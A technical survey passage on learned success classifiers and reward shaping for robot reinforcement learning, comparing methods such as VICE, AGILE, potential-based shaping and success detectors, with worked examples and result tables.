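4. The program computes rewards with the updated classifier, as r̂(s, g) = log p(success | s, g).
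5. The policy trains on these rewards.

The logarithm is 0 when the classifier is certain of success and negative otherwise. It is −1.2 at a probability of 0.3 and −4.6 at 0.01. If the policy also learns from older attempts, the program has to recompute their rewards, because the original ones came from an earlier version of the classifier.

Suppose the classifier at first scores the state of holding a cup over the sink at 0.3 and every other unfinished state at 0.01. The robot learns to hold the cup there, so the stored states fill up with held cups labelled 0. Retraining on them lowers their score until the robot gains nothing by staying there. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning makes a similar correction, but it needs full demonstrations, whereas this loop needs only examples of the outcome.

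The loop can help both when the off-goal reward makes stopping short the best policy and when it only traps a learner that has not found the goal. In both cases, the loop removes the reward that keeps the robot at the sink, but the robot still has to discover how to let go of the cup without dropping it.

### VICE and questions to a person

In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) called their version of the loop VICE. They tested it on three simulated tasks, supplying examples of success for each: steering a point through a maze (1,000 examples), walking a four-legged robot to a spot 3 metres away (500), and pushing a cylinder with a robot arm (10,000).

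For comparison, they trained a classifier beforehand to distinguish success examples from states that a random policy had visited. Another agent received the true reward, which was 1 inside the goal region and 0 outside. The table shows the average final distance from the goal over five runs, for agents trained to be in a success state at every step. Training them to succeed at least once gave similar results.

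| Task | Classifier trained beforehand | VICE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walking | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

When the classifier was trained beforehand, the walking robot ended almost as far from the goal as it had started. A random policy seldom gets far, so the classifier's training data probably included few of the states that a trained policy reaches.

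VICE also beat training on the true reward in walking and pushing, although the walking results varied widely between runs. Fu, Singh and colleagues attribute the advantage to shaping, since the classifier's score can rise before the robot reaches the goal region. The loop had therefore left some off-goal reward in place, which seems to have helped.

VICE could need thousands of success images. It also learned only from fresh attempts, so it needed millions of steps, too many for a real robot. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, reduced both numbers. Their version reuses stored attempts, and at fixed intervals a person labels whether the task is complete in the highest-scoring image since the last query.

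A common approach is to request labels for the examples whose classification is least certain. Singh and colleagues found that this did not work very well, because they needed to remove false positives rather than make the classifier accurate everywhere. The policy is trained to reach high-scoring states, so the false positives that matter are among them.

They trained a real robot arm to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box, and put a book into an empty slot on a shelf. Each task had 80 success images. The person answered 25 to 75 questions per task, covering about 0.4% or less of the robot's steps, and training took between 90 minutes and four hours. The table shows success rates over ten trials.

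| Training of the classifier | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before policy training only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Updated with a person's answers | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Updated with all visited states as negatives | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Updated with both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When every visited state already counts as a failure, a person's "no" adds no information. The combined method therefore ignores the "no" answers and adds the images that received a "yes" to the success examples.

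Singh and colleagues also trained the classifier on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion. A blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image is labeled 0.7. This deliberately smooths the score between failure and success, and they found it made the reward easier to learn from.

### AGILE and goals given as instructions

In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) applied the loop to instructions with a method called AGILE, which was also a baseline in the house-navigation study. The classifier's positive examples pair an instruction with a state that fulfils it, and its negative examples pair the agent's states with the instruction the agent was following. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the classifier's output exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

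In the main experiment, the agent moved around a five-by-five grid and rearranged coloured blocks. It had to follow 990 instructions, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. AGILE succeeded in 99.5% of episodes and learned faster than the same algorithm with the true reward. The agent trained with the true reward caught up only when the researchers also trained it to predict rewards, which brought its success rate to 99.9%.

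The classifier's false positive rate was between 20% and 50% over the first 20 million steps, depending on the settings. Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that these errors helped, because the agent could get easy rewards early on and faced a stricter classifier later. A frozen classifier with the same errors would have kept rewarding the agent for off-goal states.

However, AGILE needed many examples. It reached about 60% success with 8,000 pairs of instructions and goal states, and its best results required more than 100,000. In a harder task, the agent had to arrange four blocks into shapes such as a line or a square. The researchers judged 200 final arrangements by eye and found 58% correct. The rate was 92% when the grid held only the four necessary blocks and 24% when it also held four others.

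### When successes count as failures

Labelling every visited state as a failure is correct only while the policy fails. Once the robot starts delivering the cup, the stored states include cups in the sink labelled 0, while the success examples show the same thing labelled 1. Suppose the classifier trains on 100 images of the goal state, 50 with each label. Its average loss on them is

−½ · log p − ½ · log(1 − p)

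which is lowest at p = 0.5. The reward log p at the goal falls from 0 to −0.69. Under AGILE's rule, which pays only for outputs above 0.5, the reward for reaching the goal disappears.

More generally, if the classifier trains on equal numbers of success examples and stored states, its best output for a state s is

p(s) = f₊(s) / (f₊(s) + f₋(s))

where f₊(s) is the share of success examples that show s and f₋(s) is the share of stored states that do. A held cup appears only among the stored states, so its ideal score is 0, and the goal still pays more. But a policy that always succeeds in the same way can lose nearly all its reward. If 1% of the success examples show the cup in the left corner of the sink, but 50% of the stored states do, the best output there is 0.01 / 0.51, or about 0.02.

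VICE uses a different formula, but its reward at the goal also falls. Its classifier has the form

D = e^f / (e^f + π(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a. In the version by Singh and colleagues, the reward is f rather than log D. For an action with a probability of 0.8, f is 1.97 when D is 0.9 and −0.22 when D is 0.5.

*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia et al., 2020) measured the damage these labels do in GAIL, an imitation method that trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's attempts from the agent's. Once both succeed, the classifier can separate them only by the expert's incidental habits, and it then rewards the agent for copying those habits.

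Their agents followed instructions in BabyAI, a simulated grid world. To diagnose the problem, the researchers used the true reward to remove the agent's successful attempts from the negative examples, but did not give that reward to the agent. The table shows success rates with roughly 2,000 to 5,500 demonstrations per task, a sixty-fourth of the number an agent needs to master these tasks by copying the expert's actions. The last row shows results for the researchers' own remedy.

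| Method | Go to an object | Pick up an object at a given location | Put one object next to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert's actions | 67.3% | 65.2% | 26.8% |
| GAIL | 52.3% | 60.4% | 26.9% |
| GAIL without mislabelled successes | 99.5% | 98.2% | 66.7% |
| Swapped instructions and a completion check | 98.9% | 96.5% | 98.2% |

Removing the mislabelled successes raised the success rate by about 40 percentage points or more in every task. With all the demonstrations, GAIL reached 94.9% to 98.7% even with the wrong labels, so the wrong labels mainly lowered performance when there were few examples of success.

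### Ways to protect real successes

AGILE ranks the stored states in each batch by their current score and uses only the lowest-scoring fraction, ρ, as negative examples. The states it leaves out are the most likely to be successes. Bahdanau and colleagues got their best results with ρ = 25%. With larger values, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance started to decline after 100 to 200 million steps.

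This filter also leaves out the failures that score highest. If held cups score higher than everything else, a ρ of 25% keeps them out of the negative examples until they make up more than 75% of the stored states. This low value may have worked because AGILE's episodes always lasted 30 steps. An agent that finishes the task in eight steps and then leaves the blocks alone spends almost three quarters of the episode in goal states. If episodes ended on success, the stored states would contain far fewer successes, and the same setting would discard mostly failures.

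Żołna and colleagues instead pair the agent's attempts with a different instruction. For instance, an attempt to reach the red ball becomes a negative example for "go to the blue key". This label is very likely correct whether or not the attempt succeeded. But as with the mismatched videos in Robometer's training, the classifier may learn only to check whether the named object is present. It is also no longer trained on the agent's failures paired with the instruction the agent was trying to follow.

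To compensate, the researchers trained a second classifier to distinguish complete demonstrations from ones cut short, and averaged the two rewards. For putting one object next to another, this worked much better than using the true reward to remove mislabelled successes, so those labels were not GAIL's only problem in that task. The method also relied on the agent being able to declare an attempt finished. With an eighth of the demonstrations, it succeeded more than 99% of the time in all three tasks, but only 16% to 64% of the time without this option.

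*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) treats the agent's experience as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, much as Kondoh and colleagues later did with their ambiguous pairs. The correction depends on the share of successes. This share rises as the policy improves, so an estimate that suits early training can be wrong later.

In Singh and colleagues' method, the "yes" answers also help keep the classifier from giving successes low scores. Suppose there are 100 success images and 10,000 stored states, and the classifier trains on equal numbers of each. A confirmed image that is in both sets then appears 100 times as often with the label 1 as with the label 0, so the best score for it is about 0.99. The answers don't have this effect on successes that look unlike every confirmed image.

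### Learning from the outcome of each attempt

Another solution is to record whether each attempt succeeded, so that real successes never become negative examples. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) trained a vision-language model this way on both successful and failed attempts. At each moment, the model uses the instruction and five recent observations to estimate the probability that the attempt will succeed.

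The training target for the final frame is the outcome of the attempt. For each earlier frame, the target is the prediction that a slowly updated copy of the model makes when it also sees the next frame. Wu and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this procedure, with access to everything observed so far, recovers the true probability of success. Labelling every frame with the final outcome gives the same target on average, but with more noise, because every frame of a nearly perfect attempt that fails at the last moment gets 0.

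This probability differs from the output of a success classifier. An ideal classifier gives a held cup 0 because the task is unfinished, but if the current policy goes on to deliver nine out of ten held cups, the probability of eventual success is 0.9. Wu and colleagues point out that this probability is the policy's value function when only success is rewarded and there is no discounting. Using it as the reward at every step could encourage the robot to prolong an attempt, so they subtract 1, which gives holding the cup a reward of −0.1 per step.

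Wu and colleagues raise the label of a failed attempt if it resembles successful ones, because some attempts fail only by running out of time. An attempt that opens the wrong drawer might also resemble a success and get a higher label. Their experiments do not isolate the effect of raising these labels.

In simulation, the researchers used a fixed version of the reward to tune a policy on four sets of tasks, with one random seed. Success rates rose by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points. On the set with the longest tasks, the rate rose by 10.8 points, whereas tuning with Robometer lowered it by 13.8 points. The reward model had trained on 1,600 attempts by a different policy at tasks from the same benchmark, so its training attempts did not have to come from the policy it was rewarding. The reward model needed no demonstrations, but the policies had all learned from some beforehand.

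### Frozen and moving rewards

Wu and colleagues also compared a frozen reward with one that changes during training. A real robot had to pick up a carrot from a moving conveyor and stack one shuttlecock on another. For the changing reward, they trained the reward model on 50 attempts by the initial policy and tuned the policy. They then collected 50 attempts by the improved policy, updated the reward model and tuned the policy again. For the frozen reward, they trained the reward model once on all 100 attempts and then tuned the initial policy.

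| Policy | Carrot | Shuttlecock |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 32 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Tuned with the frozen reward | 36 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| Tuned with the moving reward | 42 of 50 | 43 of 50 |

Over both tasks, the success rate with the moving reward was 10 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 21. Four of its six extra successes with the carrot came from one set of five trials in which the carrot lay unusually far away. Only the policy with the moving reward trained in two stages, which could account for some of the benefit.

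Other results show that a frozen classifier can be enough. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) offer both an ordinary success classifier and VICE in *SERL*, a software package for training real robots. They chose the ordinary classifier for their two tasks with image-based rewards, routing a cable and moving an object between bins, and the resulting policies succeeded in all 100 trials of each task. Johannsmeier and Narang also froze their classifier before training the policy and achieved nearly perfect results.

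Both teams gave their robots help that Singh and colleagues, whose frozen classifier failed at every task, did not give theirs. *SERL* started each task with 20 demonstrations, which supplied half of every training batch. These demonstrations, like the operator's interventions in the experiments by Johannsmeier and Narang, probably kept the robot away from many states that a classifier might misjudge. Neither team tried a moving classifier on the same tasks, so it might have done equally well.

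Updating the reward with the policy's own states covers more failures, but only after the policy has reached them. It also cannot correct errors that the camera does not reveal, such as when a cup looks delivered but is still being held. *MURAL* (2021) modifies this loop by using a classifier that accounts for its own uncertainty and also guides the agent's exploration.

A frozen reward is easier to monitor. If the average reward falls during training, an engineer knows that the policy has changed, whereas a classifier that is still training may just be giving the same states lower scores. Continued training can also undo earlier corrections. AGILE keeps only the most recent 100,000 stored pairs, so once the policy stops visiting a false success, the negative examples of it eventually disappear and its score could rise again.

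Engineers can also train a classifier with the loop and then freeze it. Bahdanau and colleagues did this with AGILE, then made all red squares on the grid immovable. The policy's success on instructions that mentioned a red square fell from 98% to 52%, and further training the policy with the frozen classifier raised it to 69.3%. The instructions still meant the same thing, so the classifier could still classify the results while the policy learned new ways to achieve them.

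The methods also require different kinds of labels. VICE needs only success examples, however long training lasts. Singh and colleagues' method also needs a person to be available throughout training. Wu and colleagues needed the outcomes of 100 attempts per real-robot task. *GroundedDream* (2026), which trains policies in a learned simulation of the robot's surroundings, used 80 labelled attempts by the initial policy for each real task: 50 to train a success classifier, 15 to set its threshold and 15 to test it.

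In *GroundedDream*'s tests on simulated tasks, such classifiers classified 468 of 500 attempts correctly (93.6%). They missed 8 of the 276 successes and labeled 24 of the 224 failures as successes, so about one failure in nine would have received a success reward. Because the real-robot classifiers are trained only on the initial policy's attempts, new kinds of failure that appear during training would require more labels.

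## Changing how the learned score is turned into reward

The robot at the sink receives a reward of 0.3 at every step partly because the engineer uses the learned score directly as the reward. Other rules turn the same score into a different reward, and under some of them the robot gains nothing by holding the cup.

The table compares six rules, with γ = 0.99 and the robot already at the sink. The learned score is 0.3 for the held cup, 1 for the cup in the sink and 0 for the cup on the floor. A successful release ends the episode, and the robot never recovers the cup after a failed one. The last column shows the probability of success above which letting go has a higher expected return than continuing to hold the cup.

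| Reward | Hold forever | Release succeeds | Release fails | Let go if success is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score itself | 30 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| 1 if the score passes 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Plain change in the score | 0 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 30% |
| Potential-based shaping, plus 1 for success | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0% |
| One bonus of 0.3 on arrival, taken back after success, plus 1 for success | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0% |
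| The score minus 1 at every step before success | −70 | 1 | −100 | 30% |

Under the true reward, the robot should let go no matter how small its chance of success, because it has nothing to lose. Three of the six rules preserve this incentive, but all six depend on the program recognising success correctly, which only better data or a better model can ensure.

### Paying only for an exact match

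The strictest rule gives a reward only when success is certain. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) proposed a rule of this kind after testing the two kinds of reward error. In the tests, a simulated robot arm had to move its gripper to a target position. One version randomly turned failure rewards into success rewards (false positives) with a given probability, and the other turned success rewards into failure rewards (false negatives). The arm learned the task even with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance dropped sharply as false positives became more common.

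Lin and colleagues explain that a false positive draws the agent back to a state that doesn't achieve the task. This explanation fits persistent errors better than the random ones in their experiment. If the errors are independent, false positives and false negatives shrink the average gap between the goal's reward and the other rewards by the same proportion, so neither changes the best policy. The difference in their effects probably comes from noise. An untrained arm spends most of its time away from the goal, so false positives disturb far more of its rewards than false negatives do.

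The proposed remedy gives a reward of 1 if the current camera image is identical to the goal image, and −1 otherwise. An image of a held cup then earns −1, like any other failure, as long as it differs from the goal image. However, a camera almost never takes exactly the same picture twice, so the robot would almost never earn the 1, even when it reaches the goal.

Goal relabelling solves this problem. When the program trains on a stored step, it can replace the original goal with the image the robot reached on that step. The step then counts as a success at reaching that image. Relabelling is valid because the goal doesn't affect how the world responds to an action. It requires a method such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions taken in pursuit of a different goal.

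One of the two refinements Lin and colleagues add is reward balancing. For 45% of training steps, the program uses the image just reached as the goal, which gives a reward of 1. For another 45%, it uses an image from later in the same attempt, and for the remaining 10% it keeps the original goal. Both of these usually give a reward of −1, so successes and failures are about equally common in training.

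Reward filtering removes likely false negatives. With γ = 0.98 and a reward of 1 per step at the goal, a robot that has reached the goal and stays there has a return of 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50. A robot that needs at least one more step can earn at most −1 + 0.98 · 50 = 48. The program leaves out any step with a reward of −1 and an estimated return above 49, because the robot has probably reached an acceptable state that the strict rule missed.

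The strict reward can still waste time, because the robot aims for one exact image when other states would do. Let t₁ be the smallest number of steps to any acceptable state and t₂ the smallest number to the exact goal image. Let d be the largest number of steps that the robot could need to get from one acceptable state to another. The robot can always go to the nearest acceptable state first and continue from there, so

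t₂ ≤ t₁ + d

The best policy under the strict reward reaches the exact image after t₂ steps. Since that image is itself acceptable, the policy achieves the task no later than that. Compared with the best policy under the true reward, it therefore takes at most

(t₁ + d) / t₁

times as long. With t₁ = 20 and d = 5, the delay is at most 25%. The bound applies to a fully trained policy, so it doesn't limit how long training takes. It also assumes that an image determines the state. If the gripper hides the cup, a held cup and a delivered one could produce the same image.

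In simulation, the method did nearly as well as the true reward on two reaching tasks and on pushing a rope into a given shape. On the rope task, rewards based on three kinds of learned embedding failed. The method also matched the true reward on a real arm that had to reach a position, while exact matching without balancing or filtering became unstable. Each experiment used only two random seeds.

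Later work, including *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* on language rewards, supports the concern about false positives and also reports errors that recur at recognisable states. It replaces exact matching, which needs a goal image and can't use a goal given as a sentence, with degrees of confidence. For example, Yang and colleagues' cloth-folding reward discards uncertain matches.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, offer another. Their model estimates progress twice, once by comparing the current image with the start and once by comparing it with the goal. If the estimates are F and B, with average M, an optional check multiplies each update to the progress score by a weight that includes

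w = exp(−α · ((B − F) / M)²)

where α sets how strict the check is. If F = 0.9 and B = 0.3, the relative difference is 1, and with α = 3 the weight is only 0.05. This protects against unfamiliar states where the estimates disagree. It doesn't help if both comparisons make the same mistake about a held cup.

### Choosing a threshold

Most learned scores never reach exactly 0 or 1, so engineers often give a reward of 1 when the score is above a threshold and 0 when it is below. In the cup example, any threshold above 0.3 removes the reward for the held cup. Raising the threshold removes more false positives but also rejects more real successes. In the invented example below, a classifier scores 1,000 attempts, of which 100 succeed.

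| Threshold | Successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | Share of rewards that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 64% |
| 0.95 | 50 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 85% |

The best threshold depends on how often the policy succeeds. If half of the attempts succeed and the classifier's error rates stay the same, the shares become 83%, 94% and 98%. The strictest threshold then gains little and still withholds half of the deserved rewards. An engineer might therefore start with a strict threshold and relax it as the policy improves, but training also makes the policy produce more of the failures that pass the threshold, so the error rates may change.

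*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* set its threshold using successful examples, which limits false negatives. An engineer could instead use a sample of failures and set the threshold so that, for instance, only 1% of them pass. That rate would hold only for failures like the ones in the sample. The same limitation applies to the 0.8 threshold that *VLAW* checked on 40 attempts.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* also tested a one-time reward above the threshold, without BiMI's reduction for frequent successes. With the Pixl2R reward model, this raised the Minigrid score from 12.4 to 31.2 but barely changed the Montezuma's Revenge score (0.142 before and 0.137 after). Results with a second reward model were similar. The test introduced the threshold and the switch from continuous to one-time reward together, so either could have caused the improvement.

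A threshold cannot separate successes from failures that score higher, and with Robometer, wrong-drawer attempts sometimes scored higher than successes. A threshold also discards partial credit, which may be one reason learned progress scores trained better policies than learned yes-or-no rewards in the RoboReward experiments.

### Paying for a change in the score

Potential-based shaping keeps the early guidance that a threshold removes, without paying the robot to stay at the sink.

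The discount in the shaping formula matters. It might seem simpler to pay the plain change in progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), but Tan and colleagues show that over an endless task these rewards add up to

(1 − γ) · [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …] − Φ(s₀)

Apart from the scale and a constant, this is the same return as using the score itself as the reward. Tan and colleagues conclude that the robot may prefer staying in a safe state with high progress to taking a risk to finish. In the sink example, ending the episode at a score of 1 is worth as much as keeping that score forever, so a reliable robot lets go, but one that succeeds less than 30% of the time holds on.

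Tan and colleagues instead pay

r = r_success + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On three real-robot tasks, removing the potential-based form cut average success from 85.0% to 41.3%. The robot reportedly settled in states that were good enough and failed to finish the task. Across eight real tasks, the full method reached 95.2% success, compared with 68.0% for a sparse reward, although the two used different training methods. In simulation, final success was almost the same (81.0% and 79.9%), but the full method reached 80% of its final level after 395 episodes instead of 560.

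However, r_success comes from the same model and is 1 whenever predicted progress reaches 0.95. If the model predicts progress of 0.96 when the robot is holding a cup, the robot earns the success reward for holding it. Under the shaping theorem, adding shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, even if that reward is wrong.

The shaping reward at the end of an episode also needs care. *Event2Reward* (2026) adds the discounted change in predicted progress to the environment's reward and sets the potential to zero in terminal states. *AtomicRL* (2026) instead sets the shaping reward to zero on the last step, even when the episode ends because time runs out. A robot still holding the cup at the sink at that point therefore keeps most of the reward it earned for getting there. A few steps before the time limit, the robot gains by letting go only if it would succeed more than about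 23% of the time. *AtomicRL* also changes the weight of the shaping reward linearly during training, which changes the size of this effect.

Learned potentials usually depend on images instead of full states, so *Rewarding DINO* (2026) warns that the original guarantee doesn't cover its model. Forbes and colleagues prove a broader guarantee for potentials that depend on other information, subject to a condition on how the shaping ends. The potentials still cancel as long as the same value is used at the end of one step and the start of the next. They may not cancel if an engineer updates the model between those two uses and scores the image again. *AtomicRL* avoids this by storing each potential and reusing it.

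### When the potential is wrong

Even when shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, a wrong potential can send the robot to the wrong places. Forbes and colleagues cite a 2003 proof by Wiewiora that potential-based shaping is equivalent to giving the learner particular starting values, so a wrong potential gives it wrong starting values. If the model assigns a potential of 0.5 to a bedroom and 0.1 to the hallway leading to the sink, the robot will tend to explore the bedroom until experience lowers its estimate of the bedroom's value.

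*Rewarding DINO* describes how such a potential could arise. In one demonstration of closing a drawer, the expert first moves away from the drawer, so a progress model trained on that expert would reward the robot for moving away. The paper's model gave lower scores during the detour. With this model as the potential and a correct success signal as the main reward, PPO solved several tasks that it could not solve with the success signal alone, but it never solved an assembly task.

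Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, build a score from CLIP without training on the task:

Φ(s) = 0.7 · sim(s, goal sentence) − 0.3 · sim(s, first image)

Here sim is the cosine similarity between embeddings, and the second term lowers the score of images that still look like the start. The reward is

r̂ = base + β · σ(Φ(s)) · (1 + increase in Φ)

where the base is either the score or its change, and σ(Φ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 · (Φ − 0.7))) rises steeply around a score of 0.7.

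The robot receives the σ term for staying where it is, so the shaping theorem doesn't apply. Suppose the base is the change in score and β = 0.5, the suggested default. Holding a cup with a score of 0.3 then earns the robot 0.009 per step, just under the loitering threshold of 0.010 for a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With a score of 0.6, it earns 0.13 per step, and holding the cup becomes the best policy.

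Zhang and colleagues first tested the score on 24 images from six successful simulated episodes. The score clearly rose in 13 of the 18 steps from one stage to the next, compared with 12 for the best alternative, in which a vision-language model described each image first. In the other five steps, a robot would have earned little or no reward for making progress. The test included no failed attempts, so it couldn't show what scores near misses would get. When they added Reward-Zero to a hand-written reward, PPO trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach a target faster and more reliably.

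Venugopal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy Reward Shaping*, also pay a level instead of a change. Their agents learn from fixed recordings. A model predicts which future states s⁺ tend to follow action a in state s, and the reward is

r̂(s, a, g) = −(average of ‖s⁺ − g‖²)

Because this reward is never positive, the robot receives a negative reward at every step it stands at the sink, much as in the last row of the first table.

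Replacing the sparse reward with the learned reward, while keeping the same learning algorithm, raised mean success over 13 simulated tasks from 20.0% to 44.2%. Success rose from 0% to 56% in the largest maze, but only from 18% to 19% in one puzzle. Rewards based on plain distance to the goal did worse than the sparse reward, which suggests that the predicted future states matter.

Venugopal and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that their reward preserves the shortest route to the goal. Actions must have predictable results, and the recorded behaviour must not reverse which states are closer to the goal. Squared distance to the goal must also grow with the number of steps still needed, which can fail where there are walls.

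Suppose a robot is stuck behind a wall 3 metres from the goal, and the way round keeps it 5 metres away until it arrives. Take a simplified reward equal to minus the squared distance from the robot's current position to the goal, with γ = 0.99 and zero reward after it arrives. Staying put gives −9 per step, for a discounted total of −900. A 20-step detour totals about −455, so the robot should take it. A 60-step detour totals about −1,130, so staying behind the wall becomes the best policy. The actual method may avoid this if the recorded behaviour shows a way round.

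### Taking bonuses back after success

Another approach gives the agent bonuses for intermediate steps and cancels them if it succeeds. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) does this for instructions such as "put the red ball next to the green key" in the BabyAI grid world. One classifier detects when the agent has completed a simpler instruction, such as "go to the red ball". Another, trained as the agent learns, predicts whether the simpler instruction is relevant to the full one. The agent receives a bonus λ for completing a relevant instruction, at most once per simpler instruction in each episode.

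If the agent succeeds at step N, the program subtracts from the final reward

Σ λ / γ^(N − t)

where the sum covers every step t at which the agent received a bonus. Dividing by the power of γ makes up for discounting. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.3 received ten steps before success costs 0.33 at the end. A successful episode then has exactly its true return.

Agents keep the bonuses from failed episodes. Mirchandani and colleagues note that cancelling these too would preserve the best policies, but they expect it would weaken the incentive to explore. They instead limit the size of the bonus:

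λ < γ^H · r_H / n

Here H is the time limit, r_H is the reward for succeeding at the last possible step, and n is the number of simple instructions. Then an agent that collects every bonus but fails the task earns less than one that succeeds at the last possible step. For the robot at the sink, with γ = 0.99, a limit of 100 steps and a success reward of 1, a single bonus must be below 0.37. A bonus of 0.3 is safe if it is the only one, but if there are two bonuses, each must be below 0.18.

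This rule can make bonuses very small. One BabyAI task had 36 simple instructions and a limit of 128 steps, so each bonus had to be below about 0.015, while a quick success earned almost 20. Mirchandani and colleagues point out that engineers can use larger bonuses if they know the task takes less time or offers fewer subtasks.

The proof also compares failure with guaranteed success. Suppose the only route to the goal earns no bonus and works 20% of the time. Its expected return is at most 0.2, so the agent would do better to collect a bonus of 0.3 elsewhere and fail.

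The limit on the bonus works even if the classifier gives bonuses to the wrong states, because the limit depends only on the size and number of the bonuses. Learning still depends on the classifier's accuracy. With 15,000 positive and negative examples, the classifier was 99% accurate, and Mirchandani and colleagues could cut the number to 2,000 without hurting the agent's performance. With 500 examples, the agent did worse. With 100, the classifier was 66% accurate and the agent failed to learn properly.

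With the accurate classifier, ELLA sped up learning on most of the six main tasks, each run with three random seeds. It gave no advantage where the simple instructions were almost as hard as the full task, and little advantage where there were more than a million possible instructions.

### Letting a detector end the episode

When success ends the episode, a program has to decide when the robot has succeeded. In their real-robot experiments, Liang and colleagues used Robometer's success threshold for this, with a limit of 240 steps. Their recipe subtracts 1 from the predicted progress at every step, so the robot is no longer rewarded for loitering. Holding a cup with a score of 0.3, for example, would give a reward of −0.7 per step.

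This arrangement rewards the robot for ending the episode quickly. If we ignore the progress scores, each extra step lowers the total reward by 1 whether the detected success is real or false, so the robot does best by going for whichever it can reach first. A robot has to hold the cup over the sink before it can drop it in, so if the held cup passes the threshold, the best policy is to stop there. The wrong drawer had a similar advantage in the experiments by Luo and colleagues.

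A detector that checks often also has many chances to be wrong. If each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive over 240 checks is 21%. Requiring several positive checks in a row would remove most of these errors, but not persistent ones, such as mistaking a held cup for a delivered one.

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) tested faulty detectors in systems where a vision-language model gives a robot one command at a time. The detector decides when the robot has completed a command and can receive the next. The researchers added false positives or false negatives at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. At 10%, neither hurt performance. At higher rates, false negatives reduced performance moderately and false positives reduced it severely, probably because the system moved on before the robot had finished.

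The researchers caution that their test may understate the harm from false negatives, because its errors were independent of one another. A detector that randomly misses half of all successes will still detect a lasting success within five checks 97% of the time. A real detector may keep missing the same success because of the camera angle, and the robot could then remain stuck on a completed command.

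Engineers can also let the policy decide when to stop. In *CaPtain* (2026), an agent controls a robot through a limited number of requests and must declare when it has finished. Late in training, it still solved the task in about 65% of episodes, but its success rate under a stricter measure fell from about 60% to 44%. In the episodes that account for this drop, it kept checking its completed work until it ran out of requests. It still rarely declared success falsely.

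The reward gave the agent little reason to stop. The agent still earned 0.25 if it solved the task without declaring success, and the penalty for further requests had a cap. The critic network also predicted a value of about 1 for every state after the task was solved, so it gave the agent no credit for stopping. *CaPtain* recommends training the critic to predict whether the agent both solves the task and declares it finished.
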